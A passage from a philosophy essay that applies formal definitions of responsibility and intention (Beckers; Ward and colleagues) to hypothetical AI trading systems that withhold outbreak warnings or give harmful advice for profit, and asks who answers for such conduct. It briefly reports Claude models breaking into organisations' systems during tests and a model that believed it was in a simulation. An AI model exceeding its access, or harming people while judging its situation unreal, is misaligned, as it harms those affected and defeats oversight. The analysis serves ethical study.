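One difference is that the rival's owners are now profiting from a crime, so the beneficiary pays principle might apply to them even if their system behaved perfectly. Another is that the virus may leave the disabled firm's computers open. A system that goes in through that opening has moved from winning customers to breaking in, as the Claude models did.

### Beckers's definition of responsibility

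Some computer scientists and philosophers have tried to define responsibility precisely enough for a machine to calculate it. A prominent attempt is Beckers's *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, presented at a 2023 machine learning conference. Beckers holds that an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided being responsible by acting differently. He treats the control condition as met whenever the system's program runs correctly, which avoids the argument about free will.

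Under the causal condition, a fact is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. A set of facts is sufficient if it guarantees the outcome whatever else varies, and an element is necessary if the set would not be sufficient without it. For example, the virus's arrival on the ward and the system's not sending an alert together guarantee that Ines is infected. The virus's arrival alone does not, because an alert would have led to precautions, so the missing alert is a cause. Longer causal routes are chains of such links.

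Beckers adds a counterfactual test because chains alone give some absurd results. Suppose two assassins are ready to shoot. The faster one decides not to, and the slower one's bullet kills the victim. The faster bullet would have made the victim collapse out of the slower one's path, so there is a chain from *not shooting* to the death. The test requires an alternative action that would not have caused the outcome by the same route or part of it. Not shooting fails this test, because shooting would have caused the death by a shorter part of the same route.

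The belief condition compares probabilities. Write Pr(O | a) for the agent's own estimate of the chance of outcome O if it does a. The condition holds if there is an alternative a′ for which either

1. Pr(O | a) > Pr(O | a′), or
2. Pr(O | a) = Pr(O | a′), and the agent thinks a is more likely than a′ to *cause* O.

Beckers puts the probability of the outcome first because of a case about a bomb with two switches. An assassin thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a colleague will turn on the first switch, which is enough to set off the bomb. The assassin turns on the second switch, which makes the explosion certain but, because of how the detonators are wired, lowers the chance that he will be a cause of it from 0.6 to 0.4. He is still obviously responsible. The second clause is for people like a member of a firing squad who is certain that the others will kill the prisoner, and so can't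 make the death less likely but can avoid being one of its causes.

In the outbreak example, suppose the system estimates Ines's chance of infection at 0.7 if it doesn't send the alert and 0.2 if it does. It estimates Tomas's chance at 0.6 if it recommends staying open and 0.3 if it recommends closing.

| Version | Does the system's conduct cause an infection? | Does it think it could have lowered the risk? | Responsible for the infection? |
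|---|---|---|---|
| Public-data trade | No, if the only alternative is not to trade | No | No |
| Withheld warning | Yes | Yes, from 0.7 to 0.2 | Yes |
| Bad advice | Yes | Yes, from 0.6 to 0.3 | Yes |
| Lucky shares | No | No | No |

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which consists mainly of the difference between the two probabilities, plus a weighted term for any increase in the chance of being a cause. If that weight is zero, the system's degree of responsibility is 0.5 for Ines's infection and 0.3 for Tomas's, so silence can score higher than harmful advice. Foot and Quinn would want the difference between doing and allowing to affect the score, but the definition treats an omission as another value of the action variable.

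The result in the first row of the table depends on which alternatives we include. In the public-data trade, the system could have sent the health department an unrequested warning. If the department would have acted on it, and the system thought it might, then the system's silence also meets both conditions. The fund's promise doesn't change the result, though most people would think it matters a great deal. Beckers would probably reply that he is defining responsibility, which he regards as weaker than blame and prior to it. He says that a definition of blame must also consider the burden on the agent and how good or bad the outcome is. He also sets aside responsibilities that come from social roles, such as a captain's for the ship. The promise can be counted among these, but until someone adds it, the definition gives the same result for a trader who only keeps quiet and one who also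 breaks a promise.

The dispute about the jammed button also applies to this definition. Suppose the health department's email was down, so the alert would not have arrived even if the system had sent it. If the model treats the email server as a variable, the system's silence counts as a cause, because it was enough by itself to ensure that no alert arrived. If the model treats the broken server as fixed background, nothing the system did made a difference. The formalism leaves that choice to whoever builds the model, and Whittle and Sartorio argued about much the same choice.

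A more serious weakness is that the formal definition uses the agent's actual beliefs, although Beckers introduces the condition in terms of what the agent should have been able to foresee. Once Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real, it could presumably tell that continuing made harm more likely than stopping, so it was responsible from then on. But if Mythos 5 had become completely certain that it was in a simulation, it would have put the chance of real harm at zero whatever it did, and the definition would have excused it even if its reasons for being certain were poor.

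Beckers suggests building the definition of responsibility into AI systems so that they try to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes. A system with that aim could achieve it by convincing itself that its victims aren't real. It would be safer to use the probabilities that the evidence supports instead of the system's own, though someone would have to decide what the evidence supports.

### What a trading system intends

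A system can be responsible in Beckers's sense without aiming at anything. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that an observer could apply to a machine. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still start the fire even if the car were going to burn anyway. The full definition also covers actions taken for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone.

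The test gives different results for the withheld warning and the bad advice. If the share price were sure to stay low, the system would have no reason to delay the alert. If Ines were sure to be infected, it would still delay the alert, because the alert would still raise the price. So it intends to keep the price low, and her infection is a side effect. When the system gives bad advice, it profits because the outbreak lasts longer. If people were going to be exposed for just as long whatever it said, it could give honest advice without reducing its profit. So it intends to prolong the exposure as a means to a higher share price.

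By this measure the bad advice is worse, which reverses the ranking by degree of responsibility. That seems right, since Tomas's illness helps the system's plan and Ines's does not. But the definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent extends to side effects that are almost certain, so a system that was nearly sure Ines would fall ill would indirectly intend her infection.

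Ward and colleagues prove that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same whatever it did. In their example, an algorithm gets a reward when someone watches its videos, and sometimes the viewer falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm still gets its reward, but it doesn't intentionally cause the viewer to fall asleep, because it can't affect whether that happens. By the same reasoning, the system in the public-data trade doesn't intend the outbreak, however much the fund earns from it.

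The definition is stricter in the case of the nephew and the thunderstorm. He believes that the walk makes his uncle's death slightly more likely, and any chance above zero is enough, so if lightning kills the uncle on the walk, the nephew has intentionally caused his death. Anyone who thinks the nephew is more like a lottery winner will find this too strict.

Since nobody can directly observe an AI system's beliefs, Ward and colleagues also propose testing for intention by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the system changes what it does. When a user told the language model GPT-4 that he might be having a heart attack and asked about aspirin, it told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it answered the question about aspirin. This suggests that it had intended to get him medical help.

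The test can mislead. GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the refusal implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him by translating the text. Ward and colleagues think GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have changed how GPT-4 weighed helpfulness against harmlessness.

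The fund's engineers could still learn something by simulating the withheld-warning case, with a share price that can't move, and checking whether the system sends the warning on time. Nobody can test Priya this way. But a system that recognises the simulation may behave differently from one managing real money, and Mythos 5 shows that the opposite mistake is also possible.

### Blame when the desires are in dispute

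Functional intention may not be enough for blame. Ward and colleagues admit that their behavioural test may ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems, since it requires only that a system adapt when someone changes its situation. A thermostat adapts in this way when it stops heating a room that a fire has warmed, but people do not blame thermostats for what they do.

The difficulty is greatest for theories that base blame on quality of will. If resentment is a response to contempt or indifference, and a system has neither, resenting it is a mistake. Strawson contrasted resentment with an "objective attitude", in which we see a person as someone to manage or cure. Engineers seem to take this attitude toward a model when they retrain it.

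Someone who thinks machines can be blamed can answer that an agent can show disregard without feeling anything. The plumber who let a child drown may have felt nothing, but he was culpable because he gave the child's life so little weight. We could measure something similar in a trading system. Suppose it sends the alert on time when a delay would earn the fund $1,000, but not when a delay would earn $50,000. The system would then be putting a price on a stranger's health, as the aunt who wanted £500,000 did.

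This reply is good but incomplete, because two systems could give the same weight to harm to Ines for very different reasons. One might represent her as a person who could suffer, while the other might only have learned that late alerts lowered its score in training. Measuring the weight can't distinguish the two systems, and a quality-of-will theorist will care about the difference.

Bare wishes are even harder to attribute to AI systems. Gloating Paul can want Vera's house without doing anything about it. On a purely functional account, a system shows that it wants an outcome only through what it does or would do. To find out whether the trading system "wants" a longer outbreak, engineers would have to give it a way to prolong one and see whether it did. This test is like the imaginary button that would have prevented Mr Green's earthquake. If the system does not prolong the outbreak even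 when it could profit, it seems to have no desire that could be called wicked. It may therefore make sense to blame the system for what it does, even if it makes no sense to blame it for what it merely hopes.

### Who answers for the conduct

Suppose Ines wants to know who is responsible for the withheld warning. She could blame the system, the company that developed it, the fund that operated it, or nobody.

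The case for blaming the system is that no person decided to delay the alert. Only the system knew about the outbreak, compared the options and chose silence. If functional disregard is enough for blame, the blame belongs to whatever made that choice. But the system can't pay Ines, and a company might be glad to let its software take the blame. When an Air Canada chatbot misled a passenger about bereavement fares, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

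The developer arguably did the most to shape the system, since it chose which behaviour to reward and discourage in training. If hundreds of funds use the same model, only the developer can correct every copy at once. Its conduct is especially hard to defend if it had already seen the model profit from other parties' troubles in simulations. The developer could reply that it sold a general-purpose model and knew nothing about the fund's promise. That defence is reasonable if it tested the model carefully and published what it found, but not if it kept quiet about the tendency.

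The fund made the promise, set the profit target and keeps the gains. Employers already have to pay for many wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong, partly because whoever profits from an activity should bear its costs. Beckers's remark about a ship's captain supports the same conclusion. This position is the strongest of the four on who should pay Ines. It is weaker as an account of blame, because a fund could test its system thoroughly and still be surprised by what it does, though strict liability could still make the fund pay.

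The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are responsible for what they can control and foresee, and nobody may have enough control over what such a machine learns to do. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. On this view, blaming the fund or the developer for something neither could have predicted would be scapegoating, and blaming the system would be pointless. Ines's infection would be closer to bad luck, and an insurance scheme might be the best response.

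That conclusion follows only if everyone took reasonable care. Otherwise it resembles Anna's and Ben's excuse at the chemical plant. The breaches at the three organisations are an easier case, because either Anthropic or its partner, acting alone, might have prevented them by checking the connections or watching the records. If so, each company's omission passes the but-for test. Anthropic both built the models and ran the tests, so although it had a partner, there was no separate operator to blame.

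Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It places this within a culture of reviewing failures without assigning blame, so it is promising to fix things without admitting guilt. A company can accept full responsibility for repairs and still leave open whether it is to blame. The people whose systems it entered may reasonably want it to address both.

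A California law that took effect in January 2026 rules out one way of exploiting the gap. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, but can still argue that they weren't at fault or that the harm was unforeseeable.

Any gap in culpability also tends to close with time. The first delayed alert may surprise the fund's manager. But if she then reads the records, sees why the system waited, and leaves it running because the trades made money, she can't claim to be surprised when it delays an alert about the next outbreak. Nobody disputes that she has desires, and she will have decided to profit from late warnings.
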